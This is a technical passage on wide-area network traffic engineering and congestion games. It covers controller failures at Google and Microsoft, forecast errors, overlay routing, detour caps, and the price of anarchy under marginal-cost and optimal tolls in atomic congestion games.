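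4. Send the new routes to the routers.

If a route breaks between two rounds, the routers move its traffic to the remaining routes without waiting for the controller.

Step 4 can cause congestion because routers do not all switch at the same moment. If two flows swap places on two full links and one moves first, both are briefly on the same link. SWAN keeps a little capacity free on the links and uses it to make changes without overloading any link, whatever order the routers switch in.

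### Keeping up with growth

Traffic on Google's B4 network grew a hundredfold in five years. Google at first added capacity by building new sites next to existing ones, but the time to compute routes rose faster than the number of sites. Hong, Mandal and colleagues (2018) explain in *B4 and After* that this slowed routine updates and also meant that, when a link failed, the network kept losing traffic until the new routes were ready.

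To fix this, Google split the problem into two levels. One program divides traffic among sites, and another divides it among the groups of switches within each site, which takes less than a second. Solving for all the groups at once would take 188 times as long.

The simplification can waste capacity because the upper level treats each site as a single point. Suppose a site has two groups of switches, with 10 units and 2 units of capacity towards the next site, and incoming traffic splits evenly between them. The weaker group can take only 2 units, so the site can send only 4 units instead of 12. Google added cheap links within each site so that the weaker group can pass traffic to the stronger one. With these links, a typical connection between sites loses only 0.6 percent of its capacity.

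Researchers have also tried machine learning, mainly to cope with errors in traffic forecasts. According to *Stable and Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Traffic Engineering* (Devraj, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2025), operators have adopted little of this work because the models adapt poorly to new conditions and their decisions are hard to interpret.

### When the controller fails

Microsoft's central controller once caused a worldwide outage through three faults. First, a bug made the controller delete all its routes, and the routers fell back on shortest paths, which don't account for congestion. Second, two links had the wrong settings, which made them look shorter than they were and attracted more traffic than they could carry. Third, the controller should have restored its routes within three minutes, but another bug made it treat the recovering routers as under maintenance. As the outage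 continued, some programs gave their own traffic a higher priority, which made the congestion worse.

Microsoft's backup copies of the controller had an accurate picture of the network throughout, but they could not help because the faulty copy was in control. Krishnaswamy and colleagues conclude that an operator cannot prevent every fault and should limit the damage any one fault can do.

Microsoft's system, BlastShield, divides the network into slices, each with its own controller. Every controller computes routes for the whole network but can change only the routers in its own slice. The controllers never communicate, so a faulty one cannot pass bad information to the others. The company also installs new software in the least important slices first.

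Krishnaswamy and colleagues used traffic data from July 2021 to simulate what would happen if the controller of the largest slice deleted its routes. The network lost 9.5 percent of its most important traffic when one controller ran all of it, and 3.9 percent when it was divided into ten slices. Dividing it into only two to four slices hardly helped, because the largest slice was still too big. Slicing also rules out some routes, because traffic can cross between slices only in certain ways. In the worst of 20 scenarios with several broken links, slicing raised the share of traffic that the network could not carry from 0.27 to 0.42 percent.

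Google took a similar step within its sites, where a single faulty controller had repeatedly disrupted all traffic passing through. It now has up to four controllers per site. Together with the two-level system and other changes, this helped raise B4's availability from 99 to 99.99 percent.

Control systems nevertheless remained a leading cause of outages. Krentsel, Saran and colleagues (2024), in *A Decentralized SDN Architecture for the WAN*, attribute 52 percent of B4's 41 largest outages over four years at least partly to the control system. In one case, controllers were shut down during routine maintenance because of a missing setting, which disrupted a large region for hours.

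Krentsel and colleagues propose removing separate routing controllers. Each router would tell all the others about its links and traffic, and each would then run the same optimisation for the whole network. The router where a packet enters would write the complete route into the packet, and the others would follow it. In tests, this took less than half of a router's computing power, and the network adapted to failures up to 100 times faster than B4. They expect it to take years of operation to find out whether the design prevents complex failures. The design does show that a manager can plan for the whole network without a central computer.

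### Old data and wrong forecasts

A controller can also do harm while it is working if its map of the network is wrong. A bug at Google once left several links out of the map. The controller crowded the traffic onto the remaining links, and more than half of the packets were lost for several minutes.

If routers lose contact with the controller, they usually keep following their last instructions. This is safe at first, but the instructions gradually go out of date. In another incident at Google, part of the control network was cut off while engineers were restoring links after maintenance. The routers had no instructions to use the restored links, so the other links stayed severely congested until engineers found and fixed the fault.

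Wrong forecasts of demand cause a similar problem. Suppose the manager of Pigou's network expects one unit of traffic and plans to split it evenly, but two units arrive. An even split now puts one unit on each road, just as selfish routing would, and total latency is 1 · 1 + 1 · 1 = 2. A toll of 1/2 on the narrow road would still limit its traffic to half a unit, and total latency would be 1/2 · 1/2 + 3/2 · 1 = 1.75, the optimum.

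If only half a unit of traffic arrives, the manager's even split is worse than doing nothing. It gives a total latency of 0.3125, compared with 0.25 if everyone takes the narrow road, as selfish users would with or without the toll.

A manager who sees the change can adapt too. The manager only has to count the traffic, send the first half unit down the narrow road and any excess down the wide one. If roadworks instead raise the wide road's latency to 3/2, the toll has no advantage over the even split, because total latency is 1 under either method.

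Wrong forecasts are a particular problem when several controllers each make their own. Devraj and colleagues found that in one large commercial network, controllers' estimates for the same period differed by more than 10 percent for a quarter of all pairs of places. In their example, 150 units of traffic can take an upper or a lower route. One controller plans to send 100 units along the upper route and 50 along the lower, while the other plans the reverse. If the first controls the start of the upper route and the second controls its end, 100 units arrive where the second has set aside room for 50. Such disagreements can overload links by 30 percent.

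Linear programming makes this worse, because a small change in the data can lead to a completely different solution. Suppose two equally large links cost 1.00 and 1.01 per unit of traffic, and either could carry all the traffic. The lowest-cost plan puts everything on the first link. If another controller's estimates reverse the two costs, its plan puts everything on the second.

Devraj and colleagues therefore add a penalty that grows with the square of the traffic. If the planner in this example adds x² + y² to the cost, where x and y are the amounts of traffic on the two links, the best split is 50.25 to 49.75 percent. Swapping the costs reverses these figures, so the two controllers almost agree. Because the penalty makes the problem slower to solve, they apply it only to the routes where disagreement is most likely. In tests on cloud providers' networks, it reduced the congestion caused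 by disagreement by a factor of 14.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues reported that disagreements between controllers did not disrupt Microsoft's network. Over 30 days, controllers' traffic shares differed by 0.15 or more on only 2 percent of routes, and a reserve of 15 percent of capacity absorbed the differences. Devraj and colleagues, who include Krishnaswamy, estimate that this method would require a reserve of 30 percent on every link, which would be very expensive.

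An operator could avoid forecasts by choosing routes that work tolerably well for any pattern of demand, but according to Devraj and colleagues, such routes typically carry far less traffic than routes based on a forecast.

### Users who disobey or reroute

If a fifth of the users assigned to Pigou's wide road take the narrow one, total latency is still only 0.76, but each of them cuts their travel time from 1 to 0.6, so others have good reason to follow. If a share q of those assigned to the wide road disobey, total latency is

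3/4 + q²/4

which is 0.81 when half of them disobey and 1 when all do. The reward for disobeying shrinks as more people do it, but it disappears only when nobody is left on the wide road.

Some senders can get around the routes a provider chooses. In an overlay network, a company with servers in several places can send a packet to one of its own servers, which then forwards it to the destination. To the provider, the detour looks like ordinary demand for two shorter trips.

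In *Understanding the Interaction Between Overlay Routing and Traffic Engineering*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2004) model this as a game between a provider that minimises delay for all traffic and an overlay that minimises delay for its own. The two take turns choosing their best routes. If the provider can split traffic among routes in any proportion, the overlay can never reduce total delay below what the provider would achieve alone, because the provider could have chosen the same flow itself.

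In a simulated network of nine nodes where 60 percent of the traffic belonged to the overlay, the routes did not settle within 100 turns. The provider's cost was on average 35.9 percent higher than before the overlay began to reroute, while the overlay's cost was only 1 percent lower. The conflict was worst when the overlay had about half the traffic, and it mattered less when links had more spare capacity.

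Smaller overlays did less harm. In a 14-node model of a large internet provider, an overlay with 8 percent of the traffic halved its own cost and raised the provider's by 3.5 percent on average. With 11 percent of the traffic, the overlay chose its best reply at every turn, but because the provider kept changing the routes in response, the overlay's cost ended up 3 percent higher than at the start.

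The overlay can stop the oscillations and lower its own cost by predicting how the provider will respond and choosing its routes accordingly, but it has to know how the provider computes its routes. This is Stackelberg routing with the roles reversed, since a user moves first and the manager follows.

### Unfair routes and capped detours

Optimal routes can be unfair, which gives users a reason to disobey a central manager. In Pigou's network, the optimal routing splits users evenly between two routes, and half of them travel for twice as long as the rest. *The price of anarchy is maximized at the percolation threshold* (2014) calls this split unstable in a social sense.

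In the five cities that Çolak and colleagues studied, more drivers would gain from optimal routing than would lose. They suggest compensating the losers, or asking drivers to give other people's delay only a small weight. In Pigou's network, if everyone gives the delay they cause others a tenth of its full weight, 91 percent take the narrow road. This achieves a third of the possible saving, and the wide road takes only 10 percent longer than the narrow one. Small weights also achieve a disproportionately large part of the saving in all five cities.

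In 2005, Jahn, Möhring, Schulz and Stier-Moses proposed a different compromise, a cap on the detour a manager may impose. The manager first fixes a "normal" travel time for each route, such as its time on empty roads or at the user equilibrium. The manager then minimises total latency using only routes whose normal time exceeds that of the fastest route by no more than a chosen percentage. Since the permitted routes do not depend on the traffic, the problem is still convex. In tests on real road networks, the result was better than the user equilibrium and fairer than the system optimum.

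The choice of normal time matters a great deal. The two BPR roads take 20 and 10 minutes when empty. If the manager uses these as the normal times and caps detours at 50 percent, nobody is allowed to take the slower road. All 7,000 travellers must then use the faster one, where the trip takes 164 minutes.

At the user equilibrium, both trips take 21.0 minutes. If the manager uses these times instead, any cap permits both roads, and the manager can choose the system optimum. Travellers on the slower road then need 22.3 minutes, 6 percent more than at the equilibrium but 56 percent more than the 14.3 minutes on the other road. The cap therefore keeps people off routes that are normally slow, but still allows some to travel much more slowly than others.

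A manager could instead cap the actual difference in travel time. If nobody in Pigou's network may travel more than 25 percent longer than anyone else, at least 80 percent of users have to take the narrow road. At 80 percent, total latency is 0.84, which still achieves 64 percent of the possible saving. Such a cap is harder to apply in a large network, because whether a route is permitted depends on the traffic the manager is trying to plan.

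## Can a planner with full control compute better routes than tolls produce?

A planner can compute the system optimum for a whole city when traffic can split in any proportion. The problem becomes harder in the atomic model when each large user must take a single route, like a bulk data transfer that can't be split. The latency of a link then depends on the number of users x on it, so if the latency is x, two users each need 2 units of time.

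The first difficulty is that there can be several equilibria. Suppose again that two users with half a unit of traffic each share Pigou's network. A fixed toll of 1/2 on the narrow road is optimal for a crowd of small users, but here it allows an equilibrium in which both users take the wide road. A user who switched to the narrow road would face a latency of 1/2 and a toll of 1/2, which together equal the wide road's latency of 1. Total latency at this equilibrium is 1, as high as at the worst equilibrium without a toll. A toll of 1/4 makes the optimum the only equilibrium, because the narrow road then costs 3/4 for a user alone on it and 5/4 each for two, compared with 1 on the wide road.

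### How charging for delay can make traffic worse

In the atomic model, the marginal-cost toll on a link with x users is the delay that each of them causes to the other x − 1:

τ(x) = (x − 1) · (ℓ(x) − ℓ(x − 1))

Under a marginal-cost toll, a user who is alone on a link pays nothing. This toll produces the best routes in Pigou's network with two users. But *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) proves that over all networks with linear latency functions, marginal-cost tolls raise the worst price of anarchy from 2.5 to 3. In the paper's example, two users travel from different origins to the same destination, and every link has latency x. At the worst equilibrium, total latency is 2 without tolls and 6 with them.

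In the network that produces these numbers, each user has a direct link to the destination. Each can also take a detour over two other links to the other user's origin and then along that user's direct link.

| Situation | Travel time | Toll | User cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both users go direct | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both users take detours | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| One user goes direct while the other stays on the detour: cost to the first | 2 | 1 | 3 |

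Suppose both users are on detours, each with a travel time of 3. Without tolls, either would switch to their direct link to cut their time to 2. This would raise the other user's time to 4, and that user would switch too, since their own direct link is now empty. Both would end up with a travel time of 1. With the toll, the first user gains nothing by switching, so both can stay on the detours, where they share no links and pay no tolls.

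The latency plus toll for the x-th user to join a link is x · ℓ(x) − (x − 1) · ℓ(x − 1), which is the amount that user adds to total latency. Users therefore gain by switching only if the switch lowers total latency. In the example, the first switch leaves total latency at 6, and the second lowers it to 2. When users cannot be split, the problem is no longer convex, so a flow can be far from optimal even if no single user's switch would improve it. The optimum is always an equilibrium under these tolls, but users may settle at a different one.

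To see why the ratio never exceeds 3 when every link has latency x, let u be the number of users on a link at equilibrium and v the number at the optimum. Each user on the link bears a cost of u + (u − 1), and anyone who switched to it would bear at most (u + 1) + u. Since nobody gains by switching to their optimal route,

Σ u(2u − 1) ≤ Σ v(2u + 1)

For whole numbers u and v, u² + v(2u + 1) − u(2u − 1) is at most 3v². Summing this over the links and using the first inequality gives Σ u² ≤ 3 · Σ v², so total latency is at most three times the optimum.

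This is consistent with marginal-cost tolls working well when there are many small users. In a fixed network, the tolls become optimal as the number of users grows and each has less effect on congestion. In the worst cases, the network grows along with the number of users, so each user still has a significant effect on congestion.

### How hard the optimum is to find

A planner who assigns routes could avoid the bad equilibrium, but would first have to find a better flow. *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (Paccagnan and Gairing, 2021) credits Meyers and Schulz with proving that finding the optimum is NP-hard in the atomic model. Later work showed that this holds even for linear latency functions.

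NP-hardness alone would not rule out an efficient algorithm that always comes within 1 percent of the optimum. Paccagnan and Gairing therefore calculate how close an algorithm can get. If all links have latency ℓ, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a total latency of less than ρ times the optimum unless P = NP, where ρ is the highest value, over x = 1, 2, 3 and so on, of

E[P · ℓ(P)] / (x · ℓ(x))

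Here P is a random whole number that follows a Poisson distribution with mean x, and E is the average. The denominator is the total latency on a link with exactly x users. The numerator is the average total latency when the number of users varies around x, as it does when many users choose independently. The ratio is therefore the factor by which poor coordination increases average total latency on the link.

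For latency x, the average of P² is x² + x. Its ratio to x² is 1 + 1/x, which is highest at x = 1, so ρ = 2. For latency x², the corresponding ratio is 1 + 3/x + 1/x², which is also highest at x = 1, so ρ = 5. ρ is 15 for x³ and 52 for x⁴. If a network mixes latency functions, the highest ρ among them applies.

The proof combines many small puzzles. In the simplest one, two users share four links with latency x:

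| | First user takes | Second user takes |
|---|---|---|
| Row A | Links 1 and 2 | Links 3 and 4 |
| Row B | Links 1 and 3 | Links 2 and 4 |

If both users choose the same row, each link has one user and total latency is 4. If they choose different rows, they share one link and leave another empty, and total latency is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. In larger puzzles with h users and h rows, total latency is 2 − 1/h times the minimum if everyone chooses a different row. This ratio approaches 2 as h grows.

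Each user takes part in several puzzles but makes only one choice, which fixes their row in all of them. In some of these constructions, the users can match in every puzzle. In others, almost every puzzle has no two users who match, whatever they choose. Telling these two cases apart is known to be NP-hard. If an algorithm always came within a factor smaller than 2 of the optimum, the total latency it achieved would be enough to tell which case holds.

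The result also limits what a planner can do by steering users towards a good equilibrium. Even without tolls, networks with polynomial latency functions have equilibria whose ratio to the optimum grows only in proportion to the degree of the polynomials. But no efficient method can always lead users to one of them unless P = NP.

### Tolls that match the best algorithm

Paccagnan and Gairing also construct tolls that achieve the factor ρ. Letting users split their traffic would give a convex problem on which to base tolls, but its minimum total latency can be much lower than is possible when each user must take a single route. For example, a single user with a choice of ten links of latency x could send a tenth of their traffic over each for a total latency of 0.1, whereas sending it all over one link gives a total latency of 1.

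They therefore replace the total latency of each link with

p(v) = E[P · ℓ(P)]

where P is now a Poisson number with mean v, the planned traffic on the link. For latency x, this is v² + v. The user who splits among ten links now has a total of 1.1, close to the true minimum of 1.

The method has three steps:

1. Let users split in any proportion, and find the planned flow with the lowest sum of p(v) over all links. This problem is convex.
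2. For each link, choose f(x), the latency plus toll with x users, so that x · f(x) − v · f(x + 1) = x · ℓ(x) − p(v) for every x. Starting at x = 0, this equation gives f(1), then f(2), and so on. Links with no planned traffic have no toll.
3. Charge each user f(x) − ℓ(x), and let everyone choose a whole route.

For a linear latency function ax + b, the toll is fixed at a · v. This is the marginal-cost toll for small users, calculated from the planned traffic instead of the actual traffic. In Pigou's network with two users, it is the toll of 1/4 from the beginning of this section. For latency x², the toll is v · (v + x + 2), so it rises with the number of users.

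In the example with the detours, the plan sends each user over their direct link, so each direct link has a fixed toll of 1. If both users take detours, each has a cost of 3 + 1 = 4, but would have a cost of only 2 + 1 = 3 on their own direct link, so they switch. The optimum is therefore the only equilibrium in which each user settles on a single route.

The proof is short when every link has latency x. Let x be the number of users on a link at equilibrium, v the planned traffic and o the number of users at the optimum. No user can gain by switching to another route, so no user can gain by picking a route at random in the proportions of the plan either. Added up over all users, this means

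Σ x(x + v) ≤ Σ v(x + 1 + v)

The terms with x · v cancel, which leaves Σ x² ≤ Σ (v² + v). The plan minimizes the right-hand side, so that side is at most Σ (o² + o). Since o is a whole number, o ≤ o², and total latency is at most 2 · Σ o², twice the optimum.

The factor ρ also holds, apart from a small error, without an exact equilibrium, provided that users keep adjusting their routes and in the long run do about as well as they would have on their best single route. Standard learning programs achieve this in a reasonable number of rounds, whereas reaching an exact equilibrium could take very long. *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (2022) proves that finding an equilibrium with definite routes in a network is PLS-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of local-search problems with no known efficient algorithm.

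A planner can therefore simulate such programs, charge them tolls in the simulation and keep the best resulting flow. This flow is within a factor of ρ of the optimum, plus an error that the planner can make as small as it likes. No efficient algorithm for the general problem can guarantee a factor smaller than ρ, so full control does not improve the guarantee.

### Tolls that need no map

To compute these tolls, an authority must know every link's latency function and every user's possible routes. Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues look for the best tolls that use only a link's own latency function and the number of users on it. They use linear programming to find the best toll for each power of x, and if a latency function has several terms, they add these tolls together. The table compares the worst price of anarchy under each kind of toll. The second column also gives the best factor that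 an efficient central algorithm can guarantee.

| Highest power of x | Best efficiently computed tolls | Best local tolls | Best fixed local tolls | No tolls | Marginal-cost tolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.012 | 2.15 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 5.101 | 5.33 | 9.6 | 13 |
| 3 | 15 | 15.6 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 57.4 |
| 4 | 52 | 55.5 | 89.4 | 268 | 391 |

For linear latency functions, local tolls are less than 1 percent worse than tolls based on the whole network. The gap is 2 percent for quadratic functions and 7 percent for fourth-power functions. Local tolls cannot bring the ratio below 2.012 because identical links have identical tolls. When all links have latency x and each user may use only some of them, bad equilibria exist with a ratio of 2.012, and applying the same toll rule to every link does not remove them.

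Fixed local tolls are simpler still, and they do almost as well when latency is a low-degree polynomial. On a link with latency ax² + bx + c, the best such toll is 3a, regardless of traffic. Chandan, Paccagnan and colleagues point out in *Computing Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* that local tolls, unlike those based on the whole network, don't have to be recomputed whenever the network's layout changes.

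### Why the factor is close to 1 on roads

The factor of 52 for the fourth power applies to links whose latency is exactly x⁴, where an empty link takes no time and a second user multiplies the latency by 16. On a real road, one more car barely changes the travel time, so the factor does not show that tolls and central planning are useless on BPR roads.

For a linear latency function ax + b, Paccagnan and Gairing show that

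ρ = 1 + a/(a + b)

If each additional user adds 1 percent of the empty travel time, ρ is about 1.01. For a BPR road with a capacity of 2,200 vehicles an hour, the general formula gives about 1.002, and the ratio is highest when traffic is about twice the capacity. A Poisson-distributed number of vehicles with a mean of 4,600 typically differs from that mean by about 70, so random variation adds little to total latency. With only a few cars, the variation is proportionally larger, but there is almost no congestion.

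Paccagnan and Gairing find factors close to 1 for standard test networks, including Sioux Falls, Anaheim, Berlin and Chicago, so both the tolls and the central algorithm come close to the optimum there. The large factors matter where a few users can fill a link, as when transferring data or assigning jobs to computers. Paccagnan and Gairing add that even in road traffic, a few vehicles can noticeably slow a small street in a city centre.

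### Where a planner can still do better

The equivalence between tolls and central planning concerns the worst case. On a particular network, a planner may find routes that are much better than the worst-case guarantee. With ten users and three routes each, for example, a computer can try all 59,049 combinations to find the best one.

The hardness proof also does not cover network routing, because users in its puzzles choose sets of links that need not form a route. Nobody has shown that the limit ρ applies when every choice has to be a route, although the tolls achieve the factor ρ there too. A better central algorithm for networks may therefore exist. However, Meyers and Schulz proved that if latency functions can be any convex functions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any finite factor, even for routes in a network.

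A planner can also treat identical users differently. *Fair Interventions in Weighted Congestion Games* (Fischer, Gairing and Paccagnan, 2023) considers m identical users choosing among m identical links, each with latency equal to the number of users on it. A planner can give each user their own link, for a latency of 1 each. If an authority instead offers all users the same options at the same prices, there is always an equilibrium in which they all choose at random with the same probabilities. Average total latency is then at least 2 − 1/m times the optimum, which is 1.9 for ten users and approaches 2 as m grows.

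No amount of computing power removes this limit as long as the authority treats identical users alike. However, the example depends on users choosing links at random. If each user instead settles on one link, no two users share a link and the outcome is optimal without any toll.

Fischer and colleagues also extend the equivalence to users of different sizes. The factors for the best efficiently computed tolls in the table stay the same, but others rise. For instance, if every link has latency x + 1, the factor is 3/2 for users of equal size and 2 if sizes can vary. Earlier tolls by Bilò and Vinci achieved the same guarantee for polynomial latency functions, but setting them required knowing the optimal flow. The new tolls don't require this, and all users of a link pay the same toll, whatever their size.

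To set tolls, an authority still has to collect the latency functions and the users' possible routes, solve the convex problem centrally and publish the results. It does not have to enforce the routes, but the proofs assume that all users weigh tolls against travel time in the same way.

### How fragile the worst equilibria are

Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, use a stability margin, S, to measure how firmly users hold to a bad equilibrium, which the price of anarchy does not show. They add up how much each user's cost, including tolls, would rise if that user alone switched to their route in the optimum, then divide the sum by total latency at the equilibrium. S is never negative, since no user can gain by switching alone.

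In the example with the detours and marginal-cost tolls, each user has a cost of 3 whether they stay or switch, so S = 0. Hill and colleagues prove that whenever a network reaches the worst price of anarchy for its class of latency functions, every user is indifferent between their current route and their optimal one. This holds without tolls and under any local toll rule that, like those in the table, adds up the tolls for the separate terms of a latency function.

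When users clearly prefer their current routes, the equilibrium has to be better. With linear latency functions and marginal-cost tolls, the inequality used to prove the limit of 3 also shows that the price of anarchy is at most 3/(1 + S). Without tolls, the limit is 5/(2 + 3S), according to an earlier formula that Hill and colleagues cite.

| Stability margin | Limit without tolls | Limit with marginal-cost tolls |
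|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.17 | 2.73 |
| 0.25 | 1.82 | 2.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 2.00 |

Hill and colleagues use linear programming to compute limits for other latency functions and tolls. They computed limits for eight users and latency functions up to the third power, with no tolls, marginal-cost tolls, the best fixed local tolls, and the best varying local tolls. The limit fell as the margin rose in all four cases. The tolls do not depend on the margin, so an authority can benefit without knowing it. The limits may be higher than necessary, and the linear program grows exponentially with the number of users.

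Hill and colleagues infer that the worst equilibria are probably rare, because they require costs to balance exactly. They suggest that users could escape them by choosing at random among equally good routes. But an equilibrium can be almost as bad without an exact balance. Suppose the two links at the start of each detour have latency 0.95x instead of x. With marginal-cost tolls, each user's cost is then 2.9 on the detour and would be 3 on their direct link, so neither has a reason to try the direct link. Total latency is 5.8, 2.9 times the optimum.

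The margin in this case is only 0.2/5.8, or about 0.03, so a small payment is enough. If the authority pays one user slightly more than 0.1 to take their direct link, the other follows without being paid, and neither wants to switch back after the payment stops. In a larger network, however, the authority would have to know which users to pay and which routes to send them to. For that it needs a good flow to aim for, and no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find one.
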